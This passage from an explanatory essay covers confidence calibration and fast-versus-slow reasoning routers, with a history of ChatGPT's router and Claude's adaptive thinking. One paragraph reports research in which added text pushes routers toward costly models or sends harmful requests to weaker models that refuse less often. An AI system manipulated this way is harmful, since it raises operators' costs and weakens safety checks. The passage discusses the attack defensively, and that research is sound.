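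ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on half its answers and gets 80% of them right, and reports 60% confidence on the other half and gets 60% of them right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

Discrimination needs a separate measure, usually AUROC, which here compares right answers with wrong ones. Roitman compares two spam filters. The first rates every message 60% likely to be spam and has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is guessing. The second rates 500 messages at 95% and 500 at 5%, and 400 of the high-rated messages and 200 of the low-rated ones are spam. Its ECE is 0.25, but its AUROC is 0.71. An operator could correct the second filter's ratings to 80% and 40% and use them to sort messages, but no correction would help the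 first filter because it gives every message the same rating.

Roitman explains that the Brier score combines both qualities. When it is calculated from one probability per message, the useless filter gets the better score here, 0.24 against 0.27 (lower is better).

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), Yoon, Kim and colleagues removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" from a language model's written reasoning on trivia questions, then had it answer again from the edited text. Its ECE got worse, rising from 0.042 to 0.109, but its AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.837. The model now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. The 95% answers were mostly right and the 65% answers mostly wrong, so its confidence scores were less accurate but ranked the answers better. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which calibration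 and ranking were almost uncorrelated across models. An operator choosing a model for a cascade therefore can't rely on its ECE alone.

### A small gap with a large loss

Suppose the fast path assigns a confidence of 0.90 to each of 1,000 problems. This is accurate for 900 ordinary problems. The other 100 look familiar but have an altered condition, and the fast path gets only half of them right. The slow path is right 90% of the time on both kinds. If a right answer is worth 1 and using the slow path carries a penalty of 0.10, the router should use the fast path when its confidence is above 0.80.

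| Problems | Number | Reported confidence | True accuracy | Fast path yields | Slow path yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 810 | 720 |
| Familiar-looking but altered | 100 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 860 | 800 |

The average accuracy is 0.86, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.04. Confidence is above the threshold on every problem, so they all stay on the fast path. On the 100 altered problems, this loses 30 units of value compared with slow reasoning.

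If the operator corrects every score from 0.90 to 0.86, the ECE falls to zero, but the router makes the same decisions because 0.86 is still above the 0.80 threshold. Raising the threshold above 0.90 would send all 1,000 problems to the slow path and yield 800 correct answers instead of 860. All the problems have the same score, so no rule based on that score can separate the two groups. The correction would change the decision only if altered problems made up more than a quarter of the total, because average accuracy would then fall below 0.80.

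The loss also depends on how well the slow path handles altered problems. If it solved only 60% of them, roughly the rate o1 and DeepSeek-R1 achieved on Malek and colleagues' puzzles, it would yield 60 − 10 = 50 units on the 100 altered problems. The fast path yields the same amount, so the false confidence would cause no loss.

Measured gaps between confidence and accuracy also vary by type of question. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), decision models were overconfident by 4 to 12 points on average and GPT-6 Luna by 18 points. On one type of error, Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 55% to 95%. Across the decision models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model 15%.

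Pooling can hide such differences. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.028 for Jev when it pools 279,925 answers from 22 datasets. The average ECE per dataset is 0.074, over a wider set of 33 datasets that includes yes-or-no questions. Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel out in the pooled figure.

### Comparing the signals

Token probabilities require the least extra computation of any signal, since the model computes them anyway. A router can use the average probability of the answer's tokens (often expressed as perplexity, which is lower when the tokens are more probable) or the margin between the two most likely tokens. But some companies don't release these numbers. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't, and that training after pretraining can distort them. On part of a standard knowledge test, GPT-4's expected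 calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before this later training and 0.074 after.

Another method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability the model assigns to "True". Kadavath and colleagues introduced this in 2022. According to *Certainty robustness* (2026), they found that these self-evaluations correlated with accuracy in sufficiently large models, and much later work on confidence builds on theirs.

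Any chatbot can be asked to state its confidence as a number, but the numbers tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's model stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's was much closer to calibrated. Models from six companies gave 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence. That confidence was above 80% for 120 of them (72%), so a cascade with an 80% threshold would have accepted those answers.

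Stated confidence also breaks basic rules of probability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate each of four options when only one could be right. The four ratings should add up to 100%, but their totals averaged from about 135% to 243% when the user had supplied the answer, and from 198% to 315% when the model had. Two signals from the same model can also disagree sharply. On clinical questions in *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a Llama model's stated confidence averaged 0.97, while its token-based confidence averaged 0.28.

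Agreement between repeated answers often separates right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities do, but it takes more compute. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, had a one-billion-parameter model answer 250 grade-school mathematics problems ten times each. Disagreement among the ten answers predicted the model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for token probabilities. It was worse (0.73) at predicting whether a 12-billion-parameter model would fix the mistake, which matters more for routing.

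Using this signal, their router escalated 56% of problems and got 52.8% right overall, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone. But it needed ten small-model answers for every problem. If one large-model answer takes 12 times as much compute as a small-model answer, the router uses 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per problem, while always using the large model takes 12. With k repeated answers and an escalated share e, routing saves compute only if the large model uses more than k/(1 − e) times as much as the small one, which is about 23 times here. Five answers predicted mistakes about as well as ten and brought the router's compute slightly below 12 units.

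Pishehvar and colleagues also checked whether agreement measures anything beyond difficulty. On artificial arithmetic problems, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.83, about the same as a simple count of digits and operations (0.84). On the grade-school problems, disagreement clearly beat a difficulty measure based on the number of steps in the official solution (0.65), which a router wouldn't have. Without this comparison, disagreement's results on the two sets of problems would have looked equally strong.

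Trained confidence outputs include decision models, probes on a model's internal activations, and language models trained to state their confidence more accurately. In *When Words Fall Short* (2026), a model trained to estimate its confidence on mathematics problems reached an AUROC of 0.88. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had no such training, scored between 0.58 and 0.69 when they stated their confidence. The trained model had the advantage of being tested on the kind of problem it was trained on.

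Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, compared four untrained signals as routers. Three models answered about 10,000 questions from seven benchmarks, and each router sent questions with low-confidence answers to slow reasoning. For each signal, they used a tenth of the questions to find the threshold that used the least slow reasoning while staying within one point of the accuracy of always reasoning, then applied it to the rest. The table shows the share of questions sent to slow reasoning.

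| Signal | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin between top two tokens | 68.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Perplexity | 70.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Probability of "True" | 95.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Stated confidence | 99.2% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Perfect knowledge of wrong answers | 45.9% | 32.2% | 42.2% |

No signal worked well on all three models, and the best signal for one model could be useless on another. The share of tokens saved was also smaller than the share of questions that skipped reasoning. On GPT-OSS-20B, the margin let 32% of questions skip reasoning but saved only about 13% of the tokens, probably because those questions needed little reasoning anyway. A router with perfect knowledge would also have been four to five points more accurate than always reasoning.

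### Whether reasoning makes confidence more reliable

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On trivia, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 0.04, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary version, even though both were right on about 72% of questions. Confidence became steadily more accurate as the reasoning went on. Cutting out the passages where the model tried alternatives or backtracked raised its ECE to 0.16. (The published figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical on all six sets. This is probably a copying error and makes some of the 36 comparisons doubtful.)

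Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models and found them overconfident, often giving confidence above 85% for wrong answers. They also varied the amount of reasoning in two of them, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On graduate-level science questions, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On short factual questions, accuracy barely rose and the expected calibration error (ECE) increased. On questions that the models got wrong at every effort level, the ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

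These results are compatible because Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning with little or no reasoning, while Mei and colleagues compared smaller and larger amounts of it. Yoon and colleagues also found that forcing models to reason for longer didn't reliably improve calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5's ECE was 0.078 at low effort, 0.067 at the standard setting and 0.076 at high effort, differences too small to show a trend.

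A router can't use a confidence score produced after reasoning to decide whether to reason, even if that score is more accurate. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to give two scores. The score before reasoning should estimate the chance that the model can solve the question, and the score afterward should estimate the chance that its particular answer is right. The later score could still help a cascade decide whether to pass the question to a third stage, such as a larger model or a human.

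### Unfamiliar inputs

Confidence signals and routers tend to do worse on questions unlike those used to set them up. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) tested routers on such questions and found that, ignoring cost, none was more accurate than always using the best single model. Pishehvar and colleagues also built a nearest-neighbor router that worked well on artificial arithmetic (AUROC 0.908), where similar wording almost guarantees similar difficulty. On a benchmark without that regularity, its AUROC dropped to 0.518, about the level of guessing. They had predicted the drop before running the test.

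*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) tested confidence routing in several languages. With half the questions escalated, it beat choosing questions at random for all three model families on reading comprehension and topic classification. On a harder knowledge test, it wasn't significantly better than random for two of the three. Confidence routing reached 20–25% accuracy on that test, while perfect routing would have reached 33–36%.

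Escalating the least confident answers can also waste slow reasoning, as with the very hard problem in the earlier example. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that a stronger model helped most on problems of intermediate difficulty. A router that escalated only this middle range improved results modestly, but not for every model and task.

People can also write inputs that push a router toward the wrong path. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran et al., 2025) showed that adding certain text to any question can make open and commercial routers choose the expensive model, which raises the operator's costs. *RerouteGuard* (2026) also covers the opposite risk, that harmful requests reach a weaker model that is less likely to refuse them. Filtering out strange-looking text isn't enough, because attackers can make the added text look ordinary. Applying the same safety checks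 on both paths would reduce the harm from requests pushed to the weaker model.

### Probabilities that depend on the options

A router can compare the probability of a decision model's top option with a threshold. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested whether these probabilities stay consistent when the list of options changes. If a customer's message is about a lost card, adding "sports news" to the list shouldn't change the relative odds of "lost card" and "stolen card".

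Across 299,463 requests in Jev, every kind of added option shifted the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival by more than random variation, even when the new option received at most 0.1% of the probability. One extra option typically multiplied or divided the odds by 1.2 to 1.7, and at 255 options the factor was as high as 2.8. A factor of 1.35 would turn a probability of 0.82 into either 0.77 or 0.86, so with a threshold of 0.80, an irrelevant option could change whether a problem gets fast or slow reasoning.

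Overall accuracy and ECE barely moved when Rajput and colleagues added one option, so an average would have hidden these shifts. The top choice changed on only 5–6% of banking questions, or 15% if the new option paraphrased the rival. The size of the shifts comes from close cases, about a quarter of the questions, in which the right answer and the rival each got at least 5%.

Other models have the same problem. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the test on an open decision model, and the odds again drifted as options were added. *Prism-1* (2026) found that adding one irrelevant option shifted 2 to 10 points of probability among the existing options in several systems. To prevent this, it proposes a model that scores each option separately. Rajput and colleagues tried a similar fix by asking Jev a yes-or-no question about each option. The scores no longer depended on the list of options, but choosing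 the highest-scoring option was 8.7 points less accurate than asking about all the options together. They advise operators to reset their thresholds whenever the list changes.

### Rescaling and fresh labels

The simplest remedy, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant, T, before converting them to probabilities. With two options, T = 2 turns a confidence of 0.90 into 0.75. The operator chooses the T that best fits a sample of answers with known results.

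With two options, rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. A threshold of 0.80 on the corrected scores is the same as a threshold of about 0.94 on the original ones. Rescaling therefore lets an operator use the threshold that the decision rule gives, but it can't separate problems that had the same score. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026), recalibrating Jev closed a median of 23% of its gap to purpose-built classifiers, while a search for better-worded questions closed 72%. Using more than about 100 labeled examples improved recalibration little.

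A correction also needs labels from the kind of problem the system now faces. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) moved emotion classifiers between datasets and recalibrated them with 25 to 100 new labels. About 50 were enough for one dataset. Another, in which most emotions were rare, needed larger random samples because small ones often had no positive examples. On a third, more labels hardly helped. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), the ECE of recalibrated models rose by 1.5 to 3.1 points on a hate-speech dataset when the category frequencies changed, though it stayed well below the uncorrected level.

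New models need new corrections too. *AgentTime* (2026) had coding agents predict their own scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, while the later Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than 10. Lowering Opus 5's estimates as one would Opus 4.8's would make them less accurate.

### Separate thresholds and random audits

If some types of problem have larger gaps than others, an operator can set a threshold for each type. *RouteNLP* (2026) does this with 500 labeled examples for each combination of task and model size. Its target was to accept bad answers on no more than 5% of problems, and the measured rate was 4.2%. Like CP-Router's, its guarantee holds only on average, and it applies only if new problems resemble the labeled ones.

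In the 1,000-problem example, a separate threshold for altered problems would recover the 30 lost units. But the router would first have to identify the altered problems, and they look like ordinary ones. Separate thresholds work better for problem types that a program can recognize easily, such as language or subject.

Random audits can find groups of problems that nobody anticipated. The operator also sends a random sample of high-confidence problems to the slow path and compares the answers. In the example, the fast path makes 140 errors, and 50 of them (36%) are on the altered problems, which make up 10% of the total. Someone who reads a sample of the errors has a good chance of noticing the pattern.

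However, it takes about 300 audits to tell an accuracy of 0.86 from the reported 0.90 with reasonable confidence. At 0.10 units of slow reasoning each, they use 30 units, as much as the router loses on these 1,000 problems, so they are worthwhile only if the same pattern recurs in later problems. The slow path also makes mistakes, and an audit that only compares answers misses errors that both paths share, so a person or a reliable checker has to settle some cases.

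*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a more efficient way to audit answers, which uses a model's confidence only to sort them into bands and then checks a random sample from each band. The stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because the accuracy estimate comes from the checked answers. All eight models it tested were overconfident on a set of questions with images. Even Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated, had a calibration gap of 10 points.

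### Training for accurate probabilities

Designers can also train models to give accurate probabilities in the first place by using a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a model that reports the true probability. Under the Brier score, which is one such rule, if an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting either 0.9 or 0.5.

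Training can also improve calibration on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained reasoning models to state better-calibrated confidence, then averaged that confidence over repeated answers that agreed. Expected calibration error fell from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those in training and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. Calibration on unfamiliar questions was still slightly worse after training than it had been on familiar questions before training.

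Confidence signals can also go wrong because of the choice of training examples. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried to teach a small Gemma model to state how consistently it answered a question correctly. Almost all the training examples had high confidence, so the model learned to say 95% whatever the question.

A proper scoring rule can't supply information that the model lacks. If a model can't distinguish the altered problems from the ordinary ones in the 1,000-problem example, it gets the best Brier score by reporting 0.86 for all 1,000, which leaves the router's decisions unchanged. To report 0.50 for the altered problems, it would have to detect the altered wording and have learned from similar problems that its fast answers are often wrong.

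## What routing in released products has shown

Researchers can score a router because they know the right answers to their test problems. A company with a released product usually doesn't have right answers to the questions its users ask. It can see whether people like a reply, wait for it and come back the next day, but these signals depend on speed and style as well as accuracy.

### How ChatGPT's router chose

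OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model that answered most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them in real time. The choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and what the user had asked for, such as "think hard about this". Users who reached the usage limit got a smaller version of each model.

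Familiarity is not one of these cues, and the stated-intent cue lets users make part of the choice. Familiarity could still have influenced routing indirectly, as it can with any router that learns from which path succeeds, but OpenAI has not reported this.

OpenAI kept training the router on signals from actual use, namely when people switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. When someone gets a poor fast answer and switches to the reasoning model, the router gets an example of too little reasoning. But someone who believes a false answer has no reason to switch, and may prefer it because it came quickly. Of these signals, only measured correctness can reveal that error.

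The system card also gives an idea of how much the choice of model mattered. Without web access, the reasoning model correctly answered 55% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, and the fast model 46%. When prompts were designed to trick the models into giving prohibited content, the reasoning model avoided unsafe replies in 99.5% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the topic, compared with 93.4% to 97.8% for the fast model. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so these gaps don't measure the effect of reasoning alone.

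### The launch complaints

GPT-5's router broke during the model's launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was out of service for part of a day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). In his full statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman promised to change the router's decision boundary, show more clearly which model was answering, and make it easier to request reasoning manually.

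It is hard to tell from the outage how much the router was worth, because GPT-5 had only just come out. Most people could compare it only with older models, and many had other reasons to be unhappy. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that people missed models they had treated as friends or therapists, developers found performance worse, and many users felt they had lost control. Some suspected OpenAI of misleading them, since they had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, thought the main problem was that GPT-5 wasn't noticeably better than GPT-4.

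Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, suggested to Goldman that ChatGPT might send parts of one query to different models and join the replies, which would let small contradictions through. He couldn't confirm this. If he was right, choosing models better wouldn't remove the contradictions, because they would come from joining the replies.

OpenAI responded to several complaints within days. On August 12 it let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" and restored the older GPT-4o for all paying users, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Three days later it gave GPT-5 a warmer personality. With so many changes at once, one couldn't tell from a later fall in complaints whether the router had improved. The new menu also left some of the routing to users again. Altman had introduced the router partly to replace a list of models he called a "very confusing mess".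 The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* remarked that the new arrangement might be even more complicated for users when the router failed.

### Reasoning use rose, and OpenAI withdrew the router

Soon after the launch, Altman said that the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the standard paid plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives these figures and also describes reporting by WIRED magazine.

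The increase shows that few people had been choosing reasoning themselves, perhaps because they didn't know about it, didn't have access, or preferred a quick reply. It doesn't show that the router picked the right questions, because sending random questions to the reasoning model would also have raised its use. Some of the increase among Plus subscribers may have come from higher usage limits, which OpenAI announced in the same week.

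On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. They then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI said it wanted to maximize choice. According to The Decoder, WIRED's source said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to reply. OpenAI told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat experience and that automatic routing might return for them once the technology improved. Reasoning also costs OpenAI more to run, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treated the change as a way to save money.

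The explanations are compatible, and all concern the cost of reasoning (c in the decision rule) rather than its benefit. If people left because they had to wait, they minded the delay more than they valued the better answers. They could judge the delay, but many couldn't judge the accuracy of the answers, so their behavior would understate the value of reasoning wherever it prevented errors they wouldn't have noticed. OpenAI has not published how often the router's choices led to a right answer for either group of users.

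Subscribers to the more expensive plans kept automatic switching for longer, though it gradually became less prominent.

| Date | Free and Go | Plus and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | Router chooses (free plan; Go began later that month) | Router chooses, or the user selects the reasoning model |
| August 12, 2025 | Router chooses | User selects Auto, Fast or Thinking |
| December 11, 2025 | Fast model, unless the user selects Thinking | Router still available |
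| March 17, 2026 | Fast model, unless the user selects Thinking | Automatic switching moves to a settings menu |
| June 10, 2026 | No change | User selects a level from Instant upward, and can let Instant switch to Medium |
| August 6, 2026 | OpenAI announces a Think button for harder questions | User sets the amount of thought with a slider |
| Late October 2026 | Think button | User selects a level, with no automatic setting on the website |

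In November 2025, between two of these changes, OpenAI had divided the decision about reasoning further. GPT-5.1 Instant could decide to reason briefly, GPT-5.1 Thinking decided how long to reason, and a router called Auto still chose between them. Willison found this more confusing than the original arrangement. A user who got a poor answer could no longer easily tell whether the router had chosen the wrong model or the right model had reasoned too little.

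In late October 2026, some workplace accounts still had an option for ChatGPT to add reasoning automatically. In ChatGPT Business, a setting called "Higher intelligence" controls whether this happens when the user has selected Instant, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* explains that in accounts for large organizations and universities, Instant no longer switches to a higher level, except in workspaces that use special routing for medical questions.

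### When the effort setting changes unnoticed

Effort levels give users control only if their meaning stays the same. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the reasoning time of GPT-5.2's Standard and Light levels because it had found that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened Extended by mistake. OpenAI restored Extended on February 4, according to its *Model Release Notes*, so for 25 days subscribers who chose that level got less reasoning time than before.

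Subscribers could have noticed shorter waits, but a single faster reply might only have meant the question was easier. To detect the change, they would have needed to send the same problems before and after January 10 and compare the reasoning times. OpenAI warns that thinking times aren't comparable between models, so the same label can stand for different amounts of reasoning after an upgrade.

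ChatGPT's interface doesn't always show whether an answer used fast or slow reasoning either. With GPT-5.5, in the first half of 2026, a user who selected Thinking always saw a trace of the reasoning. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, when Instant switched to Thinking by itself, ChatGPT might not show a trace if the reasoning was brief. A user who relied on traces to check the router's choices would therefore have counted some Thinking answers as Instant ones.

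### Sensitive conversations

OpenAI also used its router for a purpose unrelated to difficulty. It announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. In its tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and better resisted attempts to get around them.

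By the end of that month, the test covered more than acute distress. Willison (2025) reproduced a statement from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, saying that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics. The switch applied to one message at a time. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but a user who didn't ask might not know that a different model had replied.

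On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated the fast model, GPT-5 Instant, and said that it now handled signs of distress as well as the reasoning model did. From then on, the router sent conversations with such signs to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model, so that help came sooner. The new training cut undesirable responses by 65–80%, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

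The decision rule fits this reversal well. A bad reply to someone in crisis can do great harm, so L is large and even a small gain in quality justifies slow reasoning. Once the fast model is as good as the slow one, slow reasoning adds no quality, so the delay isn't worthwhile however large L is. This argument depends on OpenAI's own tests, which found that the two models performed equally well.

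Sensitive conversations in general therefore no longer go to reasoning models. According to The Decoder, the December change also ended this routing for free users, which OpenAI justified by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety tests. Older models in large organizations' accounts may still route requests automatically for safety or personal finance.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later safeguard that gives the model short notes on earlier signs of risk, to help it interpret a message that looks harmless by itself. With these notes, safe responses from the default fast model improved by 39% in tests on suicide and self-harm and by 52% in tests on harm to others. In these cases the fast model had lacked information from earlier conversations, which longer reasoning about the latest message alone couldn't have supplied.

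### Ready answers to common questions

The ChatGPT feature closest to routing by familiarity is Fast answers, which OpenAI introduced on April 22, 2026. It answers common requests for information more quickly when they don't need a personalized response and ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready. OpenAI's examples include the Seven Wonders of the World and the football team with the most Super Bowl titles. Users can turn the feature off.

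Describing ChatGPT's routing as based on familiarity is an inference, because OpenAI doesn't describe how ChatGPT recognizes a suitable question. According to the announcement, the question must be common, which is close to familiarity, and ChatGPT must have high confidence in the answer. The answer also must not depend on who is asking, which leaves fewer reasons for two identical questions to need different answers.

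These are good conditions for a fast path, but some risks remain. A single game can change which team has the most Super Bowl titles, so a familiar question can need a new answer. The stored answer would have to expire, or a program would have to check it against a current source. A question about the team with the most Super Bowl defeats differs by only a word or two, so the feature also has to tell similar questions apart. OpenAI hasn't published an error rate.

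### Claude's adaptive thinking

In February 2026, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, which lets Claude models decide when and how long to reason. Besides the "low" and "high" effort levels, developers can choose "medium", at which Claude reasons moderately and may skip reasoning on the simplest requests, or "max", at which it always reasons, with no limit on depth.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then complained that its work had become worse and that it sometimes invented details. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, read five transcripts that users had sent and reported that the turns in which Claude had invented details contained no reasoning at all, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Under-thinking would produce this pattern, and the evidence is unusually specific because it compares turns within the same sessions.

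But the transcripts came from people who had complained, so they were bound to contain errors, and there were only five. The strength of the evidence also depends on how often Claude skipped reasoning overall. Suppose each transcript contained one invented detail, and Claude made errors equally often with and without reasoning. If it skipped reasoning on 80% of turns, the chance that all five details fell on turns without reasoning would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the pattern would mean little. If it skipped reasoning on only 20% of turns, the chance would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, and the pattern would be strong evidence that errors were more common without reasoning. We can't tell from Cherny's report which case applies.

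Even a strong association wouldn't prove that reasoning would have prevented the errors. Claude might skip reasoning on certain requests, such as short follow-ups that ask for a version number, and these might be error-prone with or without reasoning. For some of them, looking up the detail in a file or on the web might have worked better.

Some users said it didn't help to disable adaptive thinking, so that the model no longer decided when to reason. This counts somewhat against Cherny's explanation, but those users may have had a different problem. In an April 2026 postmortem, Anthropic blamed three product changes, including a lower default effort level. It did not name adaptive thinking's skipping of reasoning on some turns as a fault. The lower default could also have produced Cherny's pattern, because Claude skips reasoning more readily at lower effort.

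Claude may have skipped reasoning on those turns because the requests seemed familiar. A routine-looking coding request could have resembled thousands of earlier ones so closely that Claude answered at once and filled in details from other projects. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar error when it recognized Andrej Karpathy's name and credited him with a paper he didn't write. But nobody has shown that familiarity caused the Claude Code errors. The requests may instead have looked short or simple, or the lower effort setting may have been enough on its own.

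A controlled test would replay each failed turn many times from the same point in the session, with reasoning forced on and forced off. If the invented details disappeared only with reasoning on, skipping reasoning caused them. To test familiarity separately, researchers could write pairs of requests that need the same steps, one about a widely used software library and one about an obscure one, and count how often Claude reasons on each. A difference would suggest that familiarity affects the choice, provided the paired requests were similar in length and apparent complexity.

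### Cloudflare's Auto Router

ChatGPT and Claude each route between one company's own models. In October 2026, Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, released Auto Router, a more general product that chooses a model for each request a developer sends. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, it scored ten points below Claude Opus 5.5 at a third of the cost.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the value of a right answer. If the points are percentages of tasks done correctly, and Opus costs C per task, the router saves two thirds of C per task but gets 0.10 fewer right answers. It is therefore the better choice only when a right answer is worth less than about 6.7 times C. Opus cost about one cent per request in System1-Arena, which puts the limit at about 7 cents. A right answer may well be worth less than that to a developer who sorts support messages, but it will be worth more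 to one who fixes production software.

The comparison with Opus also doesn't show that the router chooses well. Suppose a cheap model costs a tenth as much as Opus and scores 15 points lower. Sending a random 26% of requests to Opus and the rest to the cheap model would also cost about a third as much as Opus, and would score about 11 points lower. The router would then beat random choice by about one point. The comparison needs a control that mixes the models at random for the same average cost, as He and Feng's test did. An operator should also check whether a single mid-priced model does as well, since learned routers often fail to beat the best single model.

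The company that sells the router produced the benchmark and chose the tasks and models to compare. To judge the router, developers would need results on their own requests, particularly because routers lose accuracy on questions unlike those used to build them.

Practitioners had doubted general routers well before this release. Making routing work is "very nontrivial," You told Goldman, comparing it with building Amazon's recommendation systems, which took experts years to refine. Anand Chowdhary, who co-founded a company that uses AI for sales, said that routing feels like magic when it works and broken when it doesn't. Robert Nishihara of the AI company Anyscale was more optimistic. He pointed out that developers can improve a system of several models one part at a time, without retraining a giant model, and You agreed that routing would last, partly because it lets companies keep using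 older models for facts that don't change.

### What a company could measure

A company with millions of users can run better tests than outsiders can. OpenAI says it adjusts thinking times based on continuing experiments, but it has published only the resulting changes. A company could test a router by randomly assigning users to three groups. The first would use the router, the second would always get the fast path, and the third would get slow reasoning on the same share of requests as the first, but chosen at random. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the extra reasoning helped, and comparing the first and third would show whether the router chose requests better than chance.

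The company would also need to grade a random sample of answers from each group. Otherwise it would be comparing only satisfaction and return visits, and a router could score well on both by giving quick, pleasant but wrong answers.

Before-and-after comparisons and complaints are still useful for finding faults. The launch outage, the shortened Extended level and Cherny's five transcripts each pointed to something a company could investigate. But complaints can't give an error rate, because they leave out everyone who didn't notice a mistake and everyone who got a right answer. They also miss over-thinking, because few people would report a correct reply that took too long.

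### Who pays for a wrong choice

The decision rule treats V, L and c as if they all fell on one person, but in a product they are divided between the company and its users. When a free ChatGPT user gets a wrong fast answer, the user bears the harm. When the router sends a question to slow reasoning unnecessarily, the user loses time and OpenAI pays for the computing.

The division can lead the user and the company to different choices on the same question. Suppose reasoning raises the chance of a right answer by nine percentage points, as on SimpleQA. If a right answer instead of a wrong one is worth $2 to the user, reasoning gains the user 18 cents on average. The wait costs the user 5 cents, so the user would want reasoning. A wrong answer costs the company an average of 5 cents, because a few dissatisfied people leave. Reasoning therefore saves the company less than half a cent but costs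 it 1 cent in computing, so a router that served only the company's interest would answer at once. If users could see which answers were wrong, more of them would leave after an error, and the two choices would move closer together.

When developers pay by the token, the provider has the opposite incentive. Reasoning is billed as output, so the provider earns more when a model reasons longer, and the developer pays for any over-thinking. Developers can limit that cost by lowering the effort level, but a setting that is too low leads to wrong answers.

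Usage limits also determine whether the router's mistakes reduce a subscriber's allowance. With GPT-5.5, automatic switching to Thinking didn't count toward a subscriber's limit on Thinking messages, so the router's mistakes used OpenAI's computing but not the subscriber's allowance. In ChatGPT Business, automatic reasoning may use the person's reasoning allowance even while Instant remains selected, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. An unnecessary escalation there could leave less reasoning for a hard problem later.

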